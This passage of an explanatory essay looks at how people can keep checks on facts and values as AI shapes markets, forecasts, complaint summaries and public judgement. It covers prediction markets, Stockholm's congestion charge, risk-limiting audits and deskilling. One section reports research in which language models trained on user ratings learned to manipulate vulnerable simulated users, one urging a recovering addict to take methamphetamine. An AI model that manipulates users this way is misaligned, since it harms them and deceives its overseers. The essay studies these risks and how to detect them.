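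Letting AI settle contracts would be a more serious change, because settlement tests a market's prices against what happened. Suppose 100 contracts on insects in different forests depend on written survey reports, and an AI system reads the reports, misreads ten, and decides who gets paid. Traders who use the same model will predict the misreadings and bet on them. The market will then seem to have been right about all 100 forests when it was wrong about ten. Comparing past prices with the settlements would not reveal this, since both contain the same mistakes. To find the mistakes, someone would have to read the reports or check the insect traps again.

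### Traders who hold back and traders who leave

Markets work partly because traders compete to trade on what they know. Suppose two AI traders both have good evidence that the insect's risk is 40%, and the contract costs 25 cents. If each tries to buy before the other, the price soon reaches 40 cents and the public learns their estimate. If both buy slowly, they get more contracts at low prices, but the price stays misleading for longer.

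Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that trading programs can learn to hold back like this without communicating. According to Galanis's summary of their simulations, the programs' collusion made the market less competitive and less efficient. Those programs weren't language models and learned by trial and error over many rounds of trading. Galanis's own experiment gives some reason to doubt that language models would do the same. His AI traders nearly always kept information out of their public messages, but they were poor at planning ahead and tended to become more truthful at the wrong moments. This didn't noticeably affect prices. More capable models with longer experience of the same market might manage better.

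People may also stop trading if they keep losing to software. Silverman and colleagues found that over 100,000 Polymarket accounts had lost at least $1,000, almost twice the number that had made that much. A cofounder of Preseen told Hürriyet Daily News that AI forecasting systems would soon dominate these markets and leave ordinary investors unable to profit. He sells such a system, so he may be too confident.

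The effect of their departure would depend on who leaves. Galanis cites research on prediction markets in which only a small minority of traders were well informed, so a market could lose most of its traders without its forecasts getting worse. But one of those who left might be an amateur collector who had seen the insect in the forest last summer. AI forecasters can replace what she learned from the news, but not what she saw herself. Markets already make poor use of such knowledge. Another study that Galanis cites found that prices in laboratory markets reflected almost all public information but less than half of what individual traders knew privately.

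### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast of extinction might persuade people to save the insect. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a mathematical account of predictions that influence what they predict. Suppose the risk would be 60% if nobody expected the insect to die out, but donors give more to a rescue the higher the published forecast *p*. The actual risk might then be

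$$r(p)=0.6-0.5p$$

A forecast of 60% would bring in enough donations to cut the risk to 30%. If the forecaster then published 30%, donations would fall and the risk would rise to 45%. Only a forecast of 40% would still be accurate after people responded to it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable. They show that repeatedly updating the forecast leads to a stable prediction if the outcome doesn't respond too strongly to the forecast. In this example, updating would lead to 40%.

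More than one forecast can also be accurate. Suppose donors pay to rescue the insect if the published forecast is 50% or lower but give up if it is higher, and that the risk is 20% with a rescue and 70% without. Either 20% or 70% would then be accurate if published. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the forecast that leads to a rescue, and no track record would show that publishing 70% did any harm.

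Human forecasts can also influence events. But if the council, the donors and the developer all consult one AI system, its forecast will influence events more than several conflicting human forecasts would. The council could ask what the risk would be if nobody acts, which wouldn't depend on the donors' response, but that is a conditional question.

### Using an AI-set price

One response to these worries is that a price only has to be accurate. The woman needs to know whether the risk to the insect is above 25%, and it doesn't matter who worked that out. If a market dominated by AI has been right about many other species, and biologists settled those contracts by setting traps, she has evidence of its reliability that doesn't rest on AI. This seems right. Such a price could easily be better than her own estimate or a local expert's, and she would be foolish to ignore it just because software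 set it.

The market would still be a poor check on her chatbot. If someone secretly replaced the model behind both the chatbot and most of the traders with one that badly underestimates risks to insects, the chatbot would put the risk at 10% and the price would be about 10 cents. The market's record would still look excellent, because it dates from before the swap. She would discover the mistake only when the contract settled, perhaps five years after the developer had felled the trees.

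The formula shows roughly how much the second opinion adds. If the chatbot's and the market's errors have a correlation of 0.7, they count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, and at 0.2 they count as about 1.7. Nobody has measured this correlation for real markets and the chatbots people use, so she can't know which case applies. Disagreement would be more useful to her, because if the chatbot puts the risk at 10% and the market price is 40 cents, at least one of them is probably far off.

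A panel of people forecasting without AI would give her a more independent comparison. Wilson's results suggest that good human forecasters are about as accurate as the best bots. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters costs over $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch's system costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A council could afford superforecasters for one important decision but not for every question a resident might ask.

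It would also have to make sure that the panel worked without AI. Telling the Future notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Online panellists could do the same undetected, like survey respondents who paste questions into a chatbot. Panellists could instead meet in a room with printed documents chosen by people, and write down their estimates before seeing the market price. Without the usual tools, they might be less accurate, so the good record of human professionals may not fully apply to them.

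People and AI systems can also make the same errors, because they read many of the same reports and reason from the same past cases. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters both put only a 5% chance on AI solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) that year. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations followed. That miss alone could be chance, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year.

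The council would therefore do better to choose panellists for what they have seen than simply because they are human. A biologist who has trapped insects in the forest and a forester who knows which trees are dying would bring evidence that no AI trader had. If the panel estimated the risk at 35% and the market price implied 12%, the gap wouldn't prove the market wrong, but the council could compare the panellists' reasons with an AI forecaster's. If the difference depended on whether the insect also lives across the valley, somebody could search for it there.

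## Learning from the consequences of acting on a value

If the council lets the developer clear the forest, somebody can eventually check whether the insect survived and whose forecast was best. The residents may also learn that they value the insect more or less than they thought. A man who expected not to mind losing it, for example, may find that he misses it. Several philosophers have argued that people can test a value this way, by living by it and seeing what happens.

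### Trying out a way of life

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to try "experiments of living", so that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically". His own upbringing was something of an experiment, as his father raised him on the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham. Mill meant to devote his life to reforming society, but at 20 he realised that he would not be happy even if every reform he wanted came about at once, and he was depressed for months. Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover, and he concluded that Bentham had undervalued feeling. Depression can have many causes, so this is weak evidence against Bentham, but the experience gave Mill a doubt about Bentham's philosophy that studying it had not.

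Dewey judged a value by whether living by it gives more satisfactory results, and he thought people learn this way all the time. When a habit runs into trouble, they work out what is wrong, imagine alternatives, try one, and compare the results with what they expected. Suppose a foreman believes that a good crew never stops before the job is done. After one of his workers collapses, he tries a two-hour midday break for a fortnight. He may find that the crew finishes just as much work, which corrects a factual belief. He may also find that he is prouder of a crew whose members look after each other than of one that never stops, which is closer to a change in values.

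Philip Kitcher applied a similar idea to whole societies in *The Ethical Project* (2011). He thinks our ancestors lived in small groups whose members needed each other but often failed to respond to each other's needs, and that moral rules began as a remedy for the resulting conflicts. On this view, one rule is better than another if it solves such problems better, much as we can judge one tool better than another without comparing them to an ideal tool. But a rule can also reduce open conflict by frightening people into silence, so Kitcher asks what people would accept in a discussion that included everyone the rule affects.

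### The abolition of slavery

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has used the end of slavery in the British Empire to study how a society corrects a moral mistake. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, she begins a lecture on the subject with John Newton, a deeply religious man who took part in the slave trade without moral scruples. Private reflection and prayer were not enough to change his view, and he looked back on the trade with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

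The British campaign against slavery used pamphlets, petitions and a boycott of slave-grown sugar, according to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023). Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. Both sides had predicted what emancipation would bring, and both were partly wrong. Planters and their allies warned that freed people would massacre white colonists or refuse to work. No massacres followed, and freed people did work, although many left the plantations to farm for themselves wherever they could get land. Many abolitionists had expected free workers to produce more sugar than slaves, but in Jamaica sugar output roughly halved.

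The complaints of enslaved people had counted for least. They had protested by running away, working slowly and rebelling. Tens of thousands rose up in Jamaica in 1831, and the authorities executed hundreds. Even the act of 1833 paid £20 million to slave owners and nothing to the people they had owned. Most of those people had to keep working unpaid for most of the week as "apprentices". In 1837, British campaigners published the account of James Williams, a Jamaican apprentice, who described floggings and punishment on a treadmill. An official inquiry confirmed much of what he said, and apprenticeship ended the following year, two years early for field workers.

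Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that experiments in living are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected can help design and interpret them. Williams's account supports her, since he knew things about apprenticeship that no one in London could have seen. Anderson also argues that freed people changed others' understanding of freedom by disputing the terms on which they would work.

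The case is limited evidence that consequences correct values. Parliament voted for emancipation before anyone could see its results, so most of the feedback that influenced the vote came from the effects of slavery, including the rebellion in Jamaica. The results of emancipation had more influence elsewhere. *Jubilee's Experiment* describes how abolitionists cited moral reform in the British colonies as proof that emancipation had succeeded. Economic change may also explain part of the British campaign's success, because many supporters lived in growing manufacturing towns and had no money invested in slavery.

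### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm ran a smaller experiment with much better measurements. From January to July 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor (about €1 to €2) each time they crossed into or out of the inner city on a weekday. Residents then voted on whether to keep the charge. The transport researcher Jonas Eliasson reports in *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014) that traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, more than the target of 10% to 15%. Traffic rose as soon as the trial ended, though not quite to its old level, and fell again when the charge returned in August 2007.

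Public opinion changed even more. The table shows the share of people with an opinion who would have voted for the charge.

| Survey | Stage | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Planning | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | During the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | After the charge returned | 65% |
| 2011 | Permanent charge | 68% |

The surveys covered slightly different areas, but Eliasson found that this made little difference. In the September 2006 referendum, 53% of Stockholm's voters chose to keep the charge. Some neighbouring municipalities also voted, and including their votes gives a majority against it. However, the only neighbouring municipalities that voted were those where polls already showed opposition.

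One explanation is that people had expected the charge to be worse than it was. Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010), in *Explaining differences in acceptability before and acceptance after the implementation*, surveyed residents before and after the trial. Afterwards, respondents thought the charge had done more to reduce congestion, pollution and parking problems than they had expected, and had cost them less. The researchers concluded that acceptance rose because people had experienced the benefits. Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2009), in *The Stockholm congestion*, similarly called the visible improvement in travel times pivotal.

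Eliasson later doubted that this was the main cause. In *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (2014), he compared six surveys and found that belief in the benefits had changed much less than support. Belief rose a little in 2006 and stayed level in 2007, while support climbed by another 12 points. By 2011 belief had fallen to about its 2004 level, but support hadn't. Even among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion, the share in favour had more than tripled from its lowest point.

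That last figure seems hard to explain by corrected expectations, but each survey sampled different people. Some of the supporters who saw no effect in 2011 may have become supporters because the roads were emptier in 2006, then forgotten the earlier traffic. Eliasson suggests that few people could remember it after several years.

Another possibility is that drivers got used to the change. Their own accounts implied that they had cut their trips across the boundary by 5% to 10%, but private car trips had fallen by about 30%. People who don't notice that they are driving less probably don't mind it much. They may also have grown used to the idea of paying for road space, as they already paid for parking.

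Another possible explanation is that people tend to accept whatever exists. Before the trial, a driver weighs a new charge against a time saving she doesn't yet have. Once the charge is in place, abolishing it would mean losing time she has come to rely on, and losses usually feel larger than gains of the same size. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, surveyed people in Gothenburg before and after the city introduced a charge in 2013. They attributed most of the change in attitudes to this preference for the status quo, and none of it to unexpectedly large benefits. Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, reached a similar conclusion from data on four cities.

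The Gothenburg survey is probably the best evidence for choosing between these explanations, though Stockholm may have been different. If people came to support the charge mainly because it had become the status quo, the later 68% is weaker evidence that the charge was a good idea, because a mediocre policy might also have gained support. The earlier 34% would also be weaker evidence against it, because the status quo in 2005 was driving for free.

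The trial clearly refuted the belief that a charge wouldn't reduce traffic. It didn't settle the fierce argument over whether a price is a fair way to share out road space, but that argument faded once the charge was in place.

### What makes feedback informative

People learn most from the results of a choice when they can see those results soon, tell what caused them, and reverse the choice if they don't like them. It also helps if anyone harmed can say so. Stockholm's charge met these conditions unusually well, but clearing the forest would meet them poorly.

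| Condition | Stockholm's charge | Clearing the forest |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Queues shrank across the city | Few residents would notice a missing insect |
| Soon | Traffic fell on the first day | The species might take years to die out |
| Attributable | Traffic rose when the charge stopped and fell when it returned | Drought or disease could also kill the insect |
| Reversible | The city could go back to free roads | Nobody could bring the species back |
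| Those harmed can speak | Drivers could complain and vote | Neither the insect nor people not yet born could object |

Even in Stockholm, drivers couldn't see all of the charge's effects. Eliasson cites an estimate that cleaner air may have prevented 25 to 30 early deaths a year in the metropolitan area, but nobody could tell who would have died. The charge's effect on poorer people also took a long time to measure, and voters in 2006 couldn't have learned it by looking at the traffic. Early studies found that the charge didn't fall more heavily on poorer people. Börjesson and Fukushima (2025) used records covering all Swedish citizens and their cars, and found that the charges in both cities were slightly regressive, taking a somewhat larger share of lower incomes.

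With irreversible choices, the first clear sign of a mistake may come when nothing can be done about it. A good record so far may not mean much either. Suppose a policy carries a 2% chance of disaster each year. The chance of getting through 30 years without one is

$$0.98^{30}\approx 55\%$$

so people could live with the policy for a generation and reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that it was safe.

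The people who make choices with distant consequences may also die before they see the results. The council could look at towns that have already cleared similar forests, or clear a small corner first, though that corner might be where the insect breeds. It would have to rely on forecasts for anything it couldn't learn in these ways.

### Judging the results

A more basic objection to testing values by their consequences is that somebody has to decide whether the consequences are good. When Jamaica's sugar output fell, a planter could call emancipation a failure, while a family growing food on its own land could call the same change freedom. Nobody could tell from the output figures which of them was right, so the experiment might seem only to confirm whatever values people already held.

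Values can affect what people think happened. In KTH's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*, Börjesson describes a "feedback loop" in which people who like the charges become more likely to think they worked, which makes them like the charges more.

Pragmatists reply that nobody has to test all their values at once. A scientist can rely on a thermometer while testing a theory, and test the thermometer later. Similarly, someone can use her other values to judge the results of living by one value, and reconsider those other values later. She may also have reactions that she didn't choose or expect. Mill, for example, discovered that he was miserable without needing a rival theory of happiness.

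People who hold a value often also make claims that they would accept as a test of it. Some defenders of slavery said that it was good for the enslaved, and by that standard every person who ran away was evidence against them.

This reply seems right, but it works only on someone who has another value that conflicts with the results. A planter who cared only about his profits could see the same runaways as a security problem. Letting enslaved people testify would have given him better evidence of what slavery was like, but he would still have had to care about what they went through. Anderson's requirement that everyone affected take part is therefore partly a way of getting better information and partly a moral commitment, which no experiment could make him accept.

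### When AI reports the results

An AI system could interfere with this kind of learning by controlling what people hear about the results. Suppose the council has the trees felled and then uses an AI system to summarise residents' letters. A family writes that its well water tastes odd, and the system files the letter under "general concerns". However often the family writes, the councillors will keep reading that the development has caused no serious problems. An altered measurement of the water would mislead them similarly.

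The danger is greater if the system also recommended the development. Suppose it did so on the false assumption that the building site drains away from the well. The same assumption would lead it to treat the family's letter as a mistake, so it would miss the harm its error had caused.

Stockholm's drivers would have been hard to mislead about traffic, which they could see, but much easier to mislead about early deaths or the effect on people with low incomes. AI therefore has the most power over feedback where people already depend on someone else to tell them what happened.

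### When AI changes the person who judges

A system could also report outcomes accurately but change how people judge them. Suppose the insect has died out, the jobs have arrived, and the woman deciding about the forest originally rated the loss at −40. If months of conversation with an assistant have raised her rating to −5, she will tell the council that it all went well.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Researchers usually train AI systems as if people's preferences were fixed, but in this model each action by the AI can change the person's preferences as well as the world.

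In their main example, the AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob hates the idea at first and scores the first showing at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later showing at +100. Suppose for simplicity that doing nothing always scores 0. An AI system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he goes along will try to maximise

$$U=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

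where *H* is the number of steps, *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the AI's action, and *R* is the score that Bob gives it in his state of mind *θ* at that step. Showing him conspiracy theories every time gives a total of

$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2)$$

This beats doing nothing whenever there are more than two steps, so the system converts him. Anyone who looked at his ratings would see one bad score followed by a long run of excellent ones.

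Letting the original Bob judge everything would protect him here, because he would score every showing at −100. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would have the AI keep him one and draw him back in if he ever lost interest. Making the system look only one step ahead would also protect Bob, because it would avoid the first showing, which scores −100. But Carroll and colleagues show that such a system might choose clickbait, which pleases people at first and later loses their trust.

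A comparison of eight ways of deciding which preferences should count found problems with all of them. One of the most cautious allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, this means the AI can only do nothing. A tutor who followed the same rule could never teach a reluctant pupil to enjoy something.

We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the influence was wrong. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematics can also describe a case where the influence seems desirable. For example, Bob's scores could equally be those of a man whom an AI taught to love jazz.

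The model shows what a system would have a reason to do, not how often real systems do it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers may reward flattery and hiding information, because people rate an answer after it has already influenced them. Later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and others tested a similar case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models to get good ratings from simulated users. When only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. One model told a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

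A company that checked a few dozen of those conversations at random could easily have missed the problem. But the users were simulated, and the experiment tested whether models would manipulate people for a good rating. It didn't measure whether real people's values changed over months.

If the council tried to protect itself by judging the clearing only by the values residents held beforehand, it would ignore anything they learned from living with the result. The same rule in Stockholm would have settled the question of the charge by the 34% figure from 2005. Judging only by the values people end up with would accept any change, including one that an AI system had produced. Stockholm's change of mind was easier to trust because residents could see the traffic for themselves, hear from opponents of the charge and vote to go back.

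## Arranging checks so that an AI error shows

Several checks protect people better than one only if they don't all rely on the same thing. Stockholm's drivers, for example, could check the city's traffic counts against the queues they saw every morning. The table lists what each of the four anchors relies on, where AI may enter, and what might reveal a fault.

| Anchor | Relies on | Where AI may enter | Sign of a fault |
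|---|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | Eyes, memory and any camera or screen in between | Software sharpens, fills in or translates what people receive | The original file, or a witness who hasn't seen the picture, contradicts it |
| Independent measurement | Calibrated instruments, a published method and complete records | A model fills gaps or sorts answers, or programs pose as respondents | One station departs from its neighbours, or people who re-code a sample get different results |
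| Prediction markets | What traders know, and the settlement source | Many traders use similar models, or AI reads the reports that settle the bets | People who forecast without AI disagree with the price, or a second reading of the reports contradicts the payout |
| Feedback from consequences | Reports of what happened, and people to judge it | AI summarises complaints or influences the people who judge | Those affected describe something the reports leave out |

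### Checks that share a weak point

Suppose a weather station records a false maximum temperature on 2% of days. If a second station has the same error rate but unrelated faults, both would be wrong on the same day 0.04% of the time, or one day in 2,500. Adding a market that settles on the first station's reading, as Polymarket's Paris contracts did, does not reduce the 2% error rate, because the market pays out on whatever the station recorded.

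Other checks may depend on that sensor. A weather service might use it to fill gaps in a neighbouring station's record, and a city might use it to judge whether its heat policy worked. Someone could then think she had four separate checks on the temperature when a single heat source beside the sensor could distort all four.

People can find overlaps between checks by listing everything each check relies on, including instruments, archives, software and staff, and looking for anything on more than one list. For example, if a journalist, a councillor and a resident have all consulted the same chatbot, their agreement adds little evidence.

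### How many items to check

Suppose an AI system has summarised thousands of letters to a city council, and 5% of the summaries contain a serious mistake. If people compare *n* randomly chosen letters with their summaries, the chance that they find no mistake is 0.95 to the power *n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(0.95)}\approx 58.4$$

so they must check 59.

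| Share of summaries that are wrong | Letters to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the checkers find nothing wrong in 59 letters, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%, but it could easily be 1%. The total number of letters hardly matters unless it is small, so checking 59 is about right for 6,000 letters or for six million.

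The calculation assumes that the checkers choose letters at random. An official who picked 59 typical letters would tend to pick the ones that AI handles well. The checkers should also draw from the original letters rather than the summaries, because a letter that the system skipped has no summary.

It also assumes that the checkers recognise every mistake they come across. If they notice only 80% of mistakes, a 5% error rate looks like 4% to them, and they need 74 letters instead of 59.

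People can also raise false alarms. In 2026, Wyoming required its counties to hand-count 5% of the ballots in certain races and compare the results with the machines' totals. Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026) reports that auditors in Campbell County found ten discrepancies and traced all of them to mistakes by the hand counters. If the county had trusted people over machines, it would have replaced correct figures with wrong ones. When a checker and an AI system disagree, it makes sense for a second person to look at the original.

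### Risk-limiting audits of paper ballots

Officials can catch faulty counting software by checking paper ballots by hand, and a risk-limiting audit is a way to decide how many to check. Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain the method in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*. Officials examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the reported winner. If they don't get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the original result.

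The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count when the reported winner actually lost. With a limit of 10%, officials have at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong outcome, whether a bug or fraud caused it.

In the simplest version, auditors need to know only who won and by how much. Suppose a candidate reportedly got 60% of the valid votes. Auditors start with a score of 1 and draw ballots one at a time. They multiply the score by 1.18 for each vote for the winner and by 0.82 for each vote for anyone else. These numbers compare how likely each ballot would be if the winner had 59% (a point less than reported, to allow for small errors) with how likely it would be in a tie:

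$$\frac{0.59}{0.50}=1.18\qquad\frac{0.41}{0.50}=0.82$$

The auditors stop when the score passes 9.9 and switch to a full count if it falls below 0.011. If the winner really has 60% of the vote, this takes 120 ballots on average. If the reported share were 52%, the multipliers would be 1.02 and 0.98, so each ballot would give very little evidence about who won, and the average would rise to 3,860.

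*The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) applies an established version of this method to the 2016 US presidential election. To have a 90% chance of finishing in one round, an audit would have needed 181 ballots in Alabama, where the margin was about 29 points, and about 96,600 in Florida, where it was 1.24 points. The paper's own method roughly halves both numbers.

If the voting system reports how it read each ballot, auditors can compare that reading with the paper, which takes far fewer ballots in a close race. Let *m* be the margin in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. With a 10% risk limit and no mismatches, Lindeman and Stark's rule is

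$$n\ge\frac{4.8}{m}$$

Auditors must check 48 ballots at a 10% margin, 480 at 1% and 2,400 at 0.2%. Close results need more checks because fewer mistakes could have changed the winner, and rarer mistakes take more ballots to rule out. Moving one vote from the loser to the winner changes the margin by two, so a false lead of 10% requires mistakes on at least 5% of ballots, and a false lead of 1% requires them on at least 0.5%. If auditors find one ballot that the machine counted for the winner but the voter marked for a loser, they must check 70 more at a 10% margin.

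In November 2026, Texas began its first statewide audit of this kind, on a US Senate race decided by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million ballots, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). By Lindeman and Stark's rule, a ballot-by-ballot comparison would need only about 40 ballots for a margin that wide.

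Two precautions from these audits would also suit AI summaries. Officials publish the machine's results before anyone knows which ballots they will check, and then choose the sample in public. The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) explains that Georgia officials posted a hash of the tallies so anyone could confirm that nobody had changed them after the audit began. In Pennsylvania, ten employees took turns rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream to produce a 20-digit number, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026). If a council chose its sample before publishing the summaries, someone could correct only the summaries that were going to be checked.

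Lindeman and Stark warn that an election audit "might be mere theater" if officials can't show that the ballots are complete and unaltered. Similarly, if a council kept only AI transcripts of residents' phone calls, checking a summary against the transcripts would not reveal a mistake in the transcripts.

### Checkers who lose practice

People may get worse at checking if AI does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced AI to highlight possible growths, and then used it on some days but not others.

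The researchers compared examinations without AI from about three months before the change and about three months after it. The 19 doctors had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, mentions seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. The clinics also became busier, with examinations rising from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more people from the waiting list. Hurried doctors may miss more. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

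Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may therefore exaggerate AI's benefits, because they compare it with doctors whom AI has already made worse. But the rate could also have been lower because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors had less time for each of them.

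A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
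|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection rates did not fall, but doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss. So a loss of skill is worth watching for, but there is not yet good evidence that it is common or permanent.

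Regular practice without AI is one precaution, but it may need to come with feedback. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period, so if AI did cause the fall, that much unaided work didn't prevent it.

A council could give its checkers feedback by slipping some summaries with known mistakes into the sample. If they catch 16 out of 20, they are noticing roughly 80% of mistakes and should check 74 letters. If they catch only eight, they should check about 149 and probably need some training.

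New staff may have a different problem. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes losing a skill from never developing it because AI did the work through which people usually learn. Someone who has only read AI summaries of complaints may not know what a good summary would include. She could summarise some letters herself before seeing the AI's version, which would also keep its wording from influencing hers.

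### A city reconsiders its low-emission zone

A low-emission zone is an area where a city bans or charges the more polluting vehicles. Politicians keep debating whether such zones are worthwhile. In June 2026, Spain's Congress rejected a proposal to stop requiring them, according to M.G. (2026), in *Las Zonas de Bajas Emisiones sobreviven al intento de derogación* ("Low-emission zones survive repeal attempt").

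Suppose a city has had a zone for two years and must decide whether to keep it. An AI system has sorted and summarised the 6,000 letters the council has from residents. Another program fills gaps in the city's air-quality records, and many residents have asked chatbots whether the zone works.

The council first publishes its criteria, before anyone has seen the new figures. It might decide to keep the zone if the zone has cut nitrogen dioxide, a harmful gas in exhaust fumes, by at least 5 micrograms per cubic metre and costs the poorest households no more than a stated amount. These thresholds are value judgments. Councillors can still change them later, but everyone will see the change.

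To separate the zone's effect from that of the weather or newer cars, the council compares streets inside the zone with similar streets elsewhere:

$$\text{effect}=(I_1-I_0)-(O_1-O_0)$$

Here *I* is the level inside the zone, *O* is the level outside, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. If the level fell from 40 to 30 inside and from 38 to 35 outside, the zone cut the level by 7, enough to meet the first criterion. The outside streets should be well away from the boundary, because drivers avoiding the zone could worsen the air on nearby streets and make the zone look more effective than it is.

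The city already runs electronic monitors. A university could run a second network of diffusion tubes, small tubes that absorb nitrogen dioxide for a few weeks before a laboratory analyses them. The tubes work differently from the city's monitors and would have a different owner. But laboratories often correct tube readings by placing some tubes beside an electronic monitor. If that monitor belongs to the city, its errors will affect both networks, so the university needs its own monitor. It also needs readings from before the zone began to check whether nitrogen dioxide levels have fallen since.

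The readers check the letters next. If the AI system classed 52% as against the zone and 48% as in favour, the margin is 4%, and under Lindeman and Stark's rule the readers need to check 120 letters, provided they find no mismatches. That is also more than enough to find serious mistakes in the summaries if 5% of the summaries contain them.

Letters are harder to classify than ballots. Copenhagen received 768 replies about a plan to keep petrol and diesel cars out of part of the Vesterbro district, and about 80% were critical or expressed reservations, according to B.T.'s *Københavnsk bydel nærmer sig afsked med benzinbiler* (2026) ("Copenhagen district moves closer to saying goodbye to petrol cars"). The city then reduced the zone. A person with reservations may still want a zone, so the readers should agree how to classify such letters before they start.

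In 2025, Southern California's air-quality agency received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. An AI-powered advocacy platform had generated them, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation carried by GovTech. The agency's board rejected the plan by seven votes to five. Reading such comments won't reveal whether residents wrote them, but contacting the supposed senders can. When staff contacted a sample, at least three people said they had not written to the agency or didn't know about the message, according to CleanTechnica (2026), which carries a statement by campaigners who want an investigation.

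The council therefore also hears residents in person. If it invites people from randomly chosen addresses and pays them for their time, it won't hear only from people who have strong views and a free evening. Councillors can ask follow-up questions. A plumber might explain that he can't afford a new van and now turns down jobs inside the zone, which neither network would have recorded.

Finally, the council sets a date, perhaps three years away, for a new vote under the same procedure. This gives slower effects time to appear, and people who notice a problem won't have to persuade the council to reopen the question.

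### What the plan would catch and miss

The plan has a good chance of catching an AI system that often misread or omitted letters, and a monitor whose readings drifted by a few micrograms. It would also reduce the influence of many invented letters, because only real people could attend the hearing, and it would expose a councillor who changed the standard after seeing the results.

The sample could still miss a single important letter. If only one of the 6,000 letters describes a dangerous junction that the zone has made busier, a sample of 120 has a 2% chance of including it. Both networks measure nitrogen dioxide, so neither would detect an increase in fine particles from brakes and tyres. They would also miss any harm to health that takes ten years to appear.

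People at the hearing may sincerely repeat a false claim they got from a chatbot. The councillors could check a claim about air quality against the two networks. But the plan would give them no way to tell whether AI had changed residents' values, or whether 5 micrograms was the right threshold.

### The price of checking

Checking a random sample takes little time or money. At ten minutes a letter, the city's readers could check 120 letters in 20 hours, while reading all 6,000 would take 1,000 hours. Some Wyoming counties spent between about $70 and $500 on their hand counts.

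Full counts are harder to justify. At least 50 paid workers in Tarrant County, Texas, hand-counted about 95,000 ballots after a state senate race in January 2026. They found no machine errors, only their own miscounts, according to KERA News' *Hand-counted audit of Senate runoff election draws scrutiny* (2026). The president of the local League of Women Voters called the count expensive and unnecessary. It may have reassured voters after an upset result, but a random sample could have given strong evidence with much less work.

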